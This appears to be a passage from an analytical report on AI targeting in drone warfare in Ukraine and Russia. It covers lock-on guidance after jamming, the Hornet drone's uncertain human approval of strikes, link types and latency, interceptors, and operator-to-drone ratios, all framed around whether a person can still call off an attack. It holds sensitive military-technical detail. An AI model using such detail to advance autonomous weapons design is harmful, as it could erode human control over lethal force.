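| Russian Telegram channel on the Hornet, 2026 | None given | "Above 80%" success | Warning Russian forces about the drone |

None of these is a fair test, because none had the same pilots attack the same kinds of targets with and without guidance. Pilots may save guided drones for large vehicles in the open, where the software works best. "Hit" can also mean different things. Operators told CSIS that guided drones land within a "reasonable impact radius", so they will probably reach a tank but may not strike its weakest point.

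Manufacturers often can't check their results, because jamming near the target also blinds the drones that would film the strike. By late 2024 the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its targeting software. One executive could name three tanks that had definitely been destroyed using the software, along with many supply targets.

Jamming also doesn't explain the whole difference. CSIS lists pilots' mistakes, fast-moving targets and slow video among the reasons drones miss, and guidance helps with all of them. Soldiers can learn the software in 30 minutes to a day, so an army short of skilled pilots would want it even if the enemy had no jammers.

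AI targeting can pay for itself even if it raises hit rates far less than its makers claim. An army whose drones hit 12.5 percent of the time uses eight drones for each hit, compared with about 1.3 at a hit rate of 75 percent. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Max Makarchuk, who heads AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, estimates that simple AI targeting adds about $150 to the cost of a drone. On a $500 drone, it covers that cost if it raises the hit rate from 12.5 percent to a little over 16.

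### From failed kits to mass use

The early systems often fell short of even that. Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drones in 2023. In footage published in January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

Ukrainian units first used AI-guided FPV drones on a large scale in March 2024, but had largely lost interest by June. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, blames a competitor that sold cheap kits without training anyone to use them. He has a business interest in blaming a competitor, but pilots also had complaints. One drone commander found that trees confused the software and that it mistook shiny puddles for vehicles, and his unit got the most use out of it when a target was already burning.

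The most sceptical assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), came from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. It found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

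That assessment was reasonable but soon became outdated. By the time of Chivers's investigation, NORDA had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 guidance modules, and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, had delivered over 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. But their combined total of 80,000 is only 2 percent of the four million drones that Ukraine said in 2024 it could build in a year.

AI guidance has spread much further among drones that attack supply routes well behind the front. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for these longer-range drones, which Ukrainians call "middle strike" drones. A defence source told Janes, a military intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. The source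 said most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

Russia has moved in the same direction. In May 2025, Russian developers announced that they had begun mass-producing the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators still choose the target and their drones are increasingly able to chase it.

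Jamming made armies want onboard guidance as early as 2023, but they bought it in quantity only when it worked well enough, and pilots stopped paying for it when it didn't. The more limited version, in which a person marks the target, spread first, even though Small Wars Journal and others have reported a Ukrainian test of fully autonomous drones in 2024.

### How much earlier the last decision comes

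NORDA's first modules could take control of a drone 400 metres from its target. By summer 2025, its software could do so from 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds. If the link fails immediately after the pilot marks the target, nobody can call off the attack during that time.

Pilots lose control when the link fails whether or not the drone has onboard guidance, but a drone without it usually misses. Jamming therefore used to protect whoever was at the target, including anyone the pilot would have decided to spare a moment later. A drone with guidance continues the attack even if the pilot has since changed their mind.

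Someone who objects to attacking the truck at all can refuse to mark it, so the 72 seconds make little difference to them. The delay matters more if the objection depends on something that happens late, such as a driver jumping out with his hands up.

Distance also affects what the pilot can see when deciding. If the camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a seven-metre truck spans about 11 pixels from 400 metres away and about two from 2,000 metres. A zoom lens helps, but it adds weight and cost. Without one, the pilot has to fly closer before marking anything or let the software identify the dot.

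Mex's system already does some of that work. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, he can set an approximate point several kilometres away, and the drone corrects its approach once its camera picks up the target. Its software is trained to recognise cars, trucks and motorcycles. If Mex has already seen the tank on another drone's video, he has still chosen the target himself. If he only suspects there is something worth hitting near that point, the software chooses the target, so his decision is less specific as well as earlier.

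### The Hornet

The Hornet is the most heavily used drone for which outsiders can't tell which of these is happening. Its maker is Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The catapult-launched drone has two fixed wings spanning about two metres, an electric propeller and a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. Price estimates range from under €5,000 to about $6,000. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which relies mostly on Russian studies of wreckage, dates the drone's first use in Ukraine to spring 2025. It records attacks as far as 160 kilometres behind the front, and Rozouvan's source gives a range of more than 200.

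Hornets usually fly low along supply roads, looking for military trucks. In videos that Ukrainian units publish, a red square appears around a truck and the drone dives at it. Shumlianskyi reports that the drone locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres. At its top diving speed of 200 kilometres an hour, it would hit the truck five to nine seconds later.

In most detailed accounts, a person must approve the attack after the red square appears and before the drone dives. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* summarises a report in the German newspaper BILD that the software identifies, classifies and ranks trucks, and that an operator approves the target over a Starlink satellite link. Shumlianskyi likewise describes on-screen prompts that name the type of target, and says the operator makes the choice. If these accounts are right,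 the Hornet is a semi-autonomous weapon with opt-in firing, and its operator can refuse to attack any given truck.

Ukraine's defence ministry says the operator of a middle-strike drone flies it to a chosen square on the map, and the onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*). These systems recognise military equipment, mark it and steer the drone into it. The ministry's description doesn't mention an operator approving the target, though a short public summary could easily leave that out.

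George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet can select a truck by itself even without a connection to its pilot, though he said the precise role of AI remains unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to discuss the piloting system with France 24, and the Ukrainian army didn't reply.

Russian statements are less helpful. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who designs drones for a Russian company, told state media in July 2026 that the Americans had left the Hornet drone's choice of target entirely to code, so it might hit a bus full of children (Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, reports the interview). In October he dismissed the idea that the drone had any "smart AI" and said it used preset navigation and recognition algorithms, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Preset algorithms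 could still choose a target, so he didn't strictly contradict himself. But both statements suited Russia, because the first made Ukraine look reckless and the second made its weapon look ordinary.

The physical evidence also can't settle whether a person approved a strike. A video of a red square followed by a dive looks the same whether or not an operator pressed a button. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces captured a Hornet and took it apart, but did not get the software that makes it work. Investigators of the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia were luckier, because one of those drones' computers was unencrypted. A Starlink terminal in the wreckage shows that someone could have approved a strike from 150 kilometres away, but it doesn't show whether anyone did.

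Published footage also covers only a small part of the campaign. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, cites analysts who identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. Ukraine was using more than 3,000 Hornets a month that summer. Units choose which videos to release and have little reason to release one that shows the software picking the wrong vehicle.

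Both kinds of account could be true if the drone waits for approval while it has a link and acts alone when it doesn't. X-Drone has built quadcopters that can work this way. Their pilots can call off an attack the software has chosen, but the drones could hunt by themselves if communications fail. Chivers couldn't establish whether any had done so. The operator of a Hornet set up like this could refuse to attack a particular truck while the link worked, but if the enemy jammed it, the operator could have refused only the mission to patrol that road.

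American forces may soon face the same question. The U.S. Marine Corps' 2nd Marine Division trained with Perennial Autonomy's drones in the summer of 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack*).

### Cable, relays and satellites

The argument that jamming forces armies to adopt autonomous weapons has a serious weakness, because armies have other ways to keep a link working. A jammer can't interfere with light inside an optical fibre, so the pilot of a fibre-optic drone stays in control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said in 2025 that fibre had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts the fibre-optic share at 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's, but gives no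 source. If those figures are roughly right, a person still controls many attacks to the end.

The main drawback of fibre is its weight. A coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 65 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres weigh about 1.3 kilograms without the spool. The drones that Jajcay's team flew could carry only 1.5 kilograms of explosive. A bigger drone can carry more fibre and more explosive, but the 160 kilometres that Hornets have flown would require more than 10 kilograms of fibre, twice the Hornet's payload.

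A working link also doesn't guarantee a hit. Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones miss as much as 80 percent of the time. The origin of that figure is unclear, but a fibre-optic link doesn't prevent mistakes by a tired or badly trained pilot.

Relay drones solve the horizon problem better than the jamming problem. In the earlier example, replacing the distant controller with a 1-watt relay two kilometres from the drone cuts the jammer's advantage from 4,000 to 160. That may be enough for a link that hops between frequencies, but not for a simple one. The relay is also a second aircraft that somebody has to fly and the enemy can shoot down. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia has used larger drones to carry FPV drones closer to their targets. This extends the FPV drones' reach but doesn't protect the link from a jammer on the target vehicle.

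Satellite links reach much farther and are harder to jam from the ground because their antennas point at the sky. A Starlink Mini terminal weighs about a kilogram and costs a few hundred dollars, which is acceptable on a Hornet. On a small FPV drone, it would take up most of the payload and could double the price, and each attack would destroy it.

| Method | Reach | Weight and cost | When a person can still call off the strike |
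|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | Usually 15–25 km, with 40–50 km reported | About 1.3 kg of fibre per 20 km, plus the spool | Until impact |
| Relay drone | Past hills and the horizon | A second aircraft | Until a jammer or obstacle cuts the last stretch |
| Satellite link | More than 100 km | About 1 kg and a few hundred dollars | Until the link fails, possibly in the dive |
| Onboard guidance | The last 0.4–2 km | A small module for $50–150 | Until the link fails after lock-on |

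Within about 20 kilometres of the front, an army can keep control of the final approach despite jamming, but doing so adds weight and expense, and an army that needs thousands of drones a day will often choose the cheaper module. Farther back, the drone needs software to find its way, but a satellite link can still let a person approve the target, as BILD says Hornet operators do.

Armies can also combine fibre-optic control with lock-on software. This would let a poorly trained pilot hit a moving truck but still turn the drone away if the driver raised his hands. The software prevents the pilot from calling off the attack only if the link fails and the designers have programmed the drone to continue.

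## Signal delay and attacks too fast for a person

People often cite speed as a reason for autonomous weapons, but they may mean either of two problems. One is signal delay. A Reaper crew in Nevada may see a truck in Yemen as much as a second late because the picture takes time to arrive, and a faster link would shorten that delay. The other is too little time to react. A Ukrainian machine gunner sees an incoming drone without delay but may have only six seconds to shoot it down, and a faster link would not give him more time.

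### What the delay consists of

Engineers measure video delay from "glass to glass", meaning from the camera's lens to the operator's screen. The camera captures a frame, a computer compresses it, the link carries it, another computer unpacks it and a screen displays it. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), which describes a robot that people control through a headset, notes that timers inside the software miss some of this delay because they start only after the camera has delivered a frame and stop before the display shows it. Network delay alone is an even poorer guide. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that the camera's frame rate and the compression can add a lot of delay. Once the frame appears, the operator still has to react, and the command has to travel back.

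| Stage | Large drone, high satellite | FPV drone, direct radio |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, compression and display | 0.1–0.2 s | 0.05–0.2 s |
| Picture's trip to the operator | 0.24–0.28 s | Almost nothing |
| Human reaction | 0.2–0.3 s | 0.2–0.3 s |
| Command's trip back | 0.24–0.28 s | About 0.03 s |
| Total | About 0.8–1.1 s | About 0.3–0.5 s |

The satellite and reaction times come from *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM* (2026). A geostationary satellite is 35,786 kilometres up, and radio travels at the speed of light, so better equipment cannot reduce the signal's travel time. The other figures come from small research drones. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) measured a delay of 48 milliseconds for an FPV camera and goggles, while *AirSwarm* (2025) measured about 175 milliseconds for digital video over Wi-Fi and 26 milliseconds for commands. Encryption and frequency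 hopping would probably add to these delays on a military drone.

Real satellite links are often slower than the table shows, because the signal also crosses networks on the ground. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the delay at 0.25 to 1 second each way. An FPV pilot's own reaction time is usually the largest part of the delay.

### A truck that has moved 25 metres

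Suppose a truck is driving at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second. The video takes 0.75 seconds to reach the crew, the sensor operator takes 0.25 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.5 seconds to return. When the crew sees the truck, it is already 12.5 metres past the position on the screen. When the command arrives, the truck is 25 metres past that position, so a laser aimed there would hit empty road.

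*Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena* (Dougherty, Hill and Moore, 2002) describes a simulation of this problem for the U.S. Air Force. The simulated operator always aimed at the truck's position in the latest picture, and the average miss grew in proportion to both the delay and the truck's speed. An operator who knew the delay could do better by aiming ahead of the truck.

Aiming ahead of a moving truck fails if it turns, but with laser guidance the sensor operator can keep correcting the aim until impact. A Hellfire may fly for 30 seconds while the truck covers 500 metres, so the missile would have to follow a moving target even if the link had no delay. Tracking software can also keep the camera and laser on a truck the operator has picked, and it runs on the aircraft, so the satellite delay doesn't affect it.

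Signal delay slightly reduces the crew's ability to stop a strike. If a child runs into the road during the last second, the crew will see the child too late. But the crew is unable to intervene for only one second of a 30-second flight, whereas a drone that loses its link after locking on from 2,000 metres may fly for more than a minute with nobody able to call it off.

### Taking off, landing and dogfighting

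Delay causes more trouble in flying than in choosing targets. A pilot who corrects a dip a second late may overcorrect, and near the ground that can destroy the aircraft. Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing* describes how U.S. Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Predators and smaller Pioneer drones to find how much delay was too much.

For many years the Air Force dealt with the delay by having launch crews near the war zone fly take-offs and landings by direct radio, which reaches about 170 miles according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. Software is now replacing those crews. *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover* (Garden, 2023) records a crew in the United States helping to launch and land Reapers in Kuwait by satellite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that every Reaper operator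 in training at one American wing now qualifies in automatic take-off and landing on a simulator.

Dogfighting is harder still, because both aircraft are turning quickly. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with different delays between their controls and the aircraft. They often didn't notice a delay of 0.25 seconds. At 1.25 seconds, their average score fell by more than 0.4 on a scale from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind). In earlier trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground. A satellite link that takes 0.25 to 1 second each way has a round trip of 0.5 to 2 seconds, so some links would be too slow for dogfighting.

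Even here, Thirtyacre proposes dealing with signal delay through software that manages the aircraft's speed and a display that predicts its position. But he also expects AI to fly future dogfights, so delay can be a good reason to let AI do the flying. Before a dogfight began, though, a person could still choose which aircraft to attack.

*Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM* divides the work in a similar way. It calculates the fastest speed at which a remote pilot can safely fly near obstacles:

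top speed = safe distance ÷ (link delay + human reaction time)

With 20 metres of clear space, a link delay of 0.6 seconds and a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, the speed limit for remote steering is about 85 km/h. A low-orbit satellite link with a delay of 0.08 seconds raises the limit to about 220 km/h, though the delay jumps when the drone switches satellites. Above the limit, software on the drone takes over steering and avoiding obstacles, while the operator still sets the route, activates the payload and can abort.

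Delay is therefore a reason to automate steering, landing and tracking, as armies have done, but it has never required a machine to choose the target. American crews have selected targets through satellite links for more than two decades, and the delay is shrinking. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has flown one with a low-orbit link and reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that early tests show a significant reduction in delay.

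### Six seconds to shoot

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, propeller-driven drones of Iranian design that it builds under the name Geran. Newer versions have jet engines and fly faster. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that the faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A drone flying at 550 km/h covers more than 900 metres in six seconds.

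Ukraine increasingly uses interceptor drones, which fly up and hit an aerial target or explode beside it. A Ukrainian air force officer told UNITED24 Media that they now account for 30 percent of the aerial targets Ukraine destroys. An interceptor flying at 280 km/h covers about 78 metres every second. If its pilot needs 0.4 seconds to see a change and respond, the interceptor flies 31 metres before it begins to turn, and its target is only a few metres wide.

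The time the pilot has to decide depends on how fast the two drones approach each other. Suppose the interceptor starts its final approach two kilometres from its target.

| Situation | Closing speed | Time to cover 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing a drone that flies at 180 km/h | 100 km/h | 72 seconds |
| Meeting the same drone head-on | 460 km/h | 16 seconds |
| Meeting a jet drone head-on at 550 km/h | 830 km/h | 9 seconds |

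In nine seconds, a person can look at a picture of a jet drone and press a button, but has far too little time for a careful investigation. Steering in the final second is much harder for a person, and Ukrainian companies automated that job first.

### Interceptors that wait for a click

The LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, has a top speed of 300 km/h and carries a 500-gram warhead. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* describes how it attacks. The software highlights a target, usually from up to two kilometres away. The operator checks the picture and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone flies to the target by itself. The pilot can still control the thrust and set off the warhead by hand.

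ZIRKA, another Ukrainian interceptor, similarly uses software to find and track the target but leaves the operator to decide whether to lock on, according to *Український дрон навчили самостійно переслідувати реактивні "Шахеди"* (24 Kanal, 2026). An upgraded version destroyed a jet-powered Geran-5 at about 400 km/h (Militarnyi, *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h*, 2026). *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) says that, with the software, the crew mainly had to manage the closing speed.

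In a system from MaXon Systems, the human decision comes earlier. The operator picks a target from radar tracks and clicks once, and the interceptor then flies out, recognises the enemy drone and attacks it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* says this automates 95 percent of the process and has worked in combat in the Kharkiv region. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the remaining 5 percent includes the decision to attack. More importantly, the operator commits to a radar track before the interceptor's camera has an image of the target, so if the track turned out to be a light aircraft, the software would have to detect the error.

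F-Drones demonstrated the opposite arrangement in July 2026. Its newer system needs only a target's coordinates from a radar. The operator clicks "Start", and the drone takes off, catches up with the target and locks on. A few hundred metres away, it slows down and follows the target until the operator clicks "Intercept". RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026) calls this the first fully autonomous interceptor of its type, but it uses opt-in firing, since a person must approve the strike. The company had not yet tried the system in combat. Slowing down to wait for approval works against a propeller-driven Shahed, but would let a jet drone escape.

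The operator doesn't have to be nearby. UNITED24 Media describes a remote-control system for the Sting, another interceptor, that works at up to several hundred kilometres. Its makers released footage of someone flying one from a hotel. The delay on such a link has not ruled out human control, even against fast targets.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who described Ukraine's test of ten fully autonomous attack drones, is building a battery of 64 interceptors. Small Wars Journal reports that the battery will need people only at the last step. One operator who spent two seconds on each of 64 approvals would need more than two minutes, so in a mass attack one approval might cover the whole salvo. Kokhanovskyy also thinks Ukraine should relax its rules against full autonomy.

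### Does speed force full autonomy?

Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* calls human reaction time a bottleneck in air defence against fast drones that arrive in swarms. This is clearly true of the gun crew with six seconds, but less so of air defence as a whole, because radar can give people more time. A jet drone that appears on radar 60 kilometres away takes six and a half minutes to arrive at 550 km/h, and a Shahed at 180 km/h takes 20. A person can decide to shoot one down in that time, though a low-flying drone may appear much later and a large raid may bring hundreds at once.

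Letting the machine fire is reasonable when a person has no time to decide. An operator who refused to destroy an incoming Shahed would protect no one and might let it kill people on the ground. If time allows, a person can still catch mistakes like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, or wait until a drone has passed an apartment block so that the wreckage doesn't fall on it.

The argument is much weaker for attacks on people and vehicles. Dougherty and colleagues reproduce a rough chart of how old targeting information can be before it is useless. The limit is milliseconds for aircraft and missiles, but seconds for moving ground vehicles. A truck at 60 km/h travels 200 metres while an operator spends 12 seconds judging it, and a drone overhead can easily keep it in view. A building doesn't move, and the crowd outside the president's palace doesn't become more dangerous to a drone while its pilot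 thinks.

Some cases between these two are harder. If two armed ground robots meet, the one that waits for approval may lose, and an army whose enemy has stopped asking for approval will be tempted to stop too. Little is lost by skipping approval when the target is only a machine. But enemy robots often fight among soldiers, and a robot allowed to fire at once on anything armed could kill a soldier who was about to surrender. An army could allow instant fire at vehicles that are shooting and require approval to fire at people, though its software would then have to distinguish the two reliably.

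### From defence to attack

In Ukraine, autonomous weapons technology has so far moved mostly from attack to defence, not the other way, as critics might fear if they expect armies to get used to automatic weapons in defence first. Defender Media describes the LITAVR's guidance as essentially the same as that on ordinary FPV attack drones, and says it only recently spread to interceptors. Kokhanovskyy's company tested autonomous attack drones two years before news of his interceptor battery. The Phalanx gun's automatic mode also did not lead the U.S. Navy to automate attacks on people.

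But a Phalanx is bolted to a ship, while an interceptor drone is very similar to an attack drone. Both have a camera, a small computer and a warhead, and both can fly to supplied coordinates. Euromaidan Press' *Mini air defense against FPVs and the “Peace Duck” AI interceptor* (2026) describes a Ukrainian company that combines radar, jamming, autonomous interceptors and strike drones in one system. Software that recognises a Shahed against the sky would need retraining for the harder task of finding a truck among trees, but much of the software for launching, navigating and tracking could stay the same.

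The habit of approving nearly every target may carry over from interceptors to strike drones more easily than the software does. Few civilians fly over a war zone, so an operator who approves nearly every target an interceptor finds will usually be right. An operator who did the same with a strike drone over a town would be wrong far more often, because most vehicles there are not military.

Strike drones could use the approval button too. F-Drones built an interceptor that catches a moving target, follows it and waits for a person to decide whether to attack. A strike drone with a working link could do the same above a truck, and the person would have much more time to decide.

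## Too few operators, and one operator for many vehicles

A drone can circle above a truck and wait for approval only if somebody is free to watch its camera feed. Armies are buying drones faster than they can train people to fly them, and many officers and drone makers conclude that the drones will have to do more of the work themselves. How much this weakens an operator's chance to refuse depends on which tasks the drones take over.

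### More drones than crews

The U.S. Air Force ran short of drone crews long before the war in Ukraine. Commanders kept asking for more Predator and Reaper patrols, and crews surveyed in 2011 complained of understaffing and long hours. By 2015 the Air Force was training about 180 drone pilots a year and losing about 240. It responded by cutting its round-the-clock patrols from 65 to 60, raising a monthly bonus for experienced pilots from $650 to $1,500, and starting to teach enlisted personnel to fly unarmed Global Hawk surveillance drones, rather than by letting software choose targets.

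Ukrainian forces use roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Steckler, a former U.S. Army aviation officer. He reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, and that soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. Richard Drake's RUSI commentary gives only three to four weeks for training an operator. The shorter figure may cover a basic course, and the longer one the practice a pilot needs afterwards.

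Andy Yakulis, who runs a drone-training company, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that Ukraine has nearly 90,000 dedicated operators and that Russia is increasing its force to 165,000. If Ukraine's operators all worked in teams of three, there would be 30,000 teams, and at 9,000 drones a day each team would launch one about every three days. An FPV strike can take as little as 15 minutes, so these numbers alone don't show a shortage. But many operators fly reconnaissance, cargo or interceptor drones, and all of them have to sleep and wait for targets, good weather and a free frequency. One analyst told Steckler that at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Ukraine is probably shorter of skilled pilots in the right places than of people who can operate a drone.

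Ukraine also has to replace the pilots it loses. Russian forces hunt FPV crews, but Ukraine does not publish how many operators they kill or wound. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 50,000 new pilots enlarged the force and how many replaced lost pilots. Drake argues that letting one person control many drones would also reduce losses, because fewer operators would have to work near the front and their radios would give away fewer positions.

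NATO countries have bigger budgets but far fewer trained drone operators. Drake doubts that they have the people or the training capacity to provide one operator per drone. Drones also need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and each update can require more training.

The U.S. Marine Corps had certified 32 attack drone operators by June 2026, according to Yakulis, while the Pentagon was buying more than 340,000 one-way attack drones for delivery by January 2028. At Ukraine's rate of use, those drones would last about 38 days. To match that rate with three-person teams each launching three drones a day, the United States would need 3,000 teams, or 9,000 people on duty, plus others to relieve and replace them. Yakulis says the country needs tens of thousands of operators. He profits from training operators, but his estimate is reasonable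 for a war on that scale.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

Researchers at Brigham Young University worked out a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then tested a formula for the number of robots that a person can operate at once. In its usual form, it is:

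fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand one vehicle's situation and tell it what to do. If a drone can fly unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can handle three other drones while the first flies alone. The fan-out is 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4.

Now suppose that at each turn the drone has found a possible target, and the operator needs another 60 seconds to judge it. The interaction time rises to 90 seconds, and the fan-out falls to 90 ÷ 90 + 1 = 2. The operator can now handle two vehicles instead of four, and there are only two ways to raise that number again.

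| Time the vehicle works alone | Operator's time at each turn | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 30 s, with no target to judge | 4 |
| 90 s | 90 s, including 60 s of judgment | 2 |
| 270 s | 90 s, including 60 s of judgment | 4 |
| 810 s | 90 s, including 60 s of judgment | 10 |
| 90 s | 10 s | 10 |

An operator can control ten vehicles if each can work alone for 13 and a half minutes, or if the operator spends only ten seconds on each. The two options are equally good under the formula, but they affect refusal very differently. An operator gives up nothing by ignoring a drone for 13 minutes while it flies to its target area, but gives up the decision to attack if the drone spends that time finding and attacking people. With only ten seconds per vehicle, an operator has time to press a button but often not to notice that an armed man is probably a farmer.

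The formula also overestimates how many vehicles one operator can handle, because it assumes that the vehicles need help at evenly spaced times. In a real attack, several drones may reach the same village together and find targets within seconds of one another. The operator also has to remember what each drone was doing when they last looked at it.

### From two robots to 150

Laboratory results vary widely with the task. In *Plan or not* (2014), people directed simulated search-and-rescue robots while solving puzzles. The fan-out was 1.66 when the robots couldn't plan for themselves and 2.30 when they could, so each robot took up about 60 percent of the operator's time in the first case and 43 percent in the second. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's simulated search task levelled off at about eight robots. The paper's own online experiments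 with very simple robots indicated that some tasks have no such limit.

Newer drones still need a lot of help when something goes wrong. *FleetScape* (2026) studied one person supervising a fleet of inspection drones. In trial runs, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. When a pilot had to take manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite navigation, the interruption lasted about 38 seconds, including five to work out what was happening. If every interruption took that long, one person could handle about seven drones. The researchers chose fleets of five, ten and 15 for the main study.

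The largest field tests took place under OFFSET, an urban swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one team tested its system at five urban training ranges over four years. Earlier research had put the limit at eight to 12 robots per operator, but this team aimed for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams and colleagues from another OFFSET team reported that their operator completed missions with a swarm of that size, although the operator's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold.

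These numbers are much higher than the laboratory ones because the operators gave orders to groups of vehicles. Someone who tells 30 drones to surround a building makes one decision, and the software works out where each drone should go. That is an achievement in controlling movement, but it doesn't show that one person can judge 150 strikes. If each of 150 vehicles found a possible target and the operator spent a minute judging each one, the last decision would come after two and a half hours.

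### What the operator still decides in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces already use several methods that let one operator control multiple drones. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes Lasar's Group, a unit that flies heavy bomber drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for cargo drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes software from the company Swarmer that coordinates attacks by small groups of drones.

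| System | Vehicles | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group | Up to five bombers per pilot | Flies the routes | The pilot lines up each strike |
| Ministry's multi-drone control | A group of unstated size, carrying cargo | Plans routes, avoids collisions and flies without GPS | The operator picks the area and flies the last minutes by hand |
| Swarmer | Usually three, tested with up to 25 | Chooses which drone strikes and when | The operator sets the zone, orders each attack and can abort |

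Lasar's Group needs fewer pilots but still has them control each strike. A target may be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, and a pilot used to spend most of a mission flying there and back. Now the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. If that takes five minutes and the bomber flies alone for 50, the formula gives a fan-out of 11, so one pilot can comfortably handle five bombers as long as they don't all arrive together. The pilot can still examine each target about as carefully as before and refuse to strike it.

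The ministry's system divides the work in much the same way. The operator marks an area on a map, the drones take off one after another, and the operator switches between them with a click. The ministry, which is promoting the system, says one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. Operators have no need to refuse a delivery of water, but a drone that can carry supplies to a marked point could also carry a bomb there. Whether an operator could still refuse during the last few minutes of that flight would depend on whether a person had to fly them.

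Swarmer's software goes further by choosing which drone attacks. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each of which can carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator orders a strike on a target marked in the reconnaissance video, and the software picks a bomber based on distance, battery power and remaining bombs. The operator gives up very little, because the bombers are identical and the decision that matters to the operator is whether to bomb the target at all.

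After the operator approves an attack, the drones keep bombing until the software detects that the target is destroyed, so one approval can cover several bombs. If a wounded soldier crawls out after the first explosion and raises his hands, somebody has to call off the rest. The operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, to make the signal harder for the enemy to find or jam, so an order to abort could be delayed by up to a minute. An operator can easily refuse the whole attack at the start, but may not be able to stop the next bomb after changing their mind halfway through.

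The system also needs more people than its name suggests. A crew of three, made up of an operator, a planner and a navigator, typically controls three drones. That is still fewer people per drone than an FPV team, which needs three people for one drone. The software is designed for up to 690 drones, and the advantage would grow if the same crew could control 25. But if all 25 found targets, the operator would have to judge the targets faster or approve them in batches.

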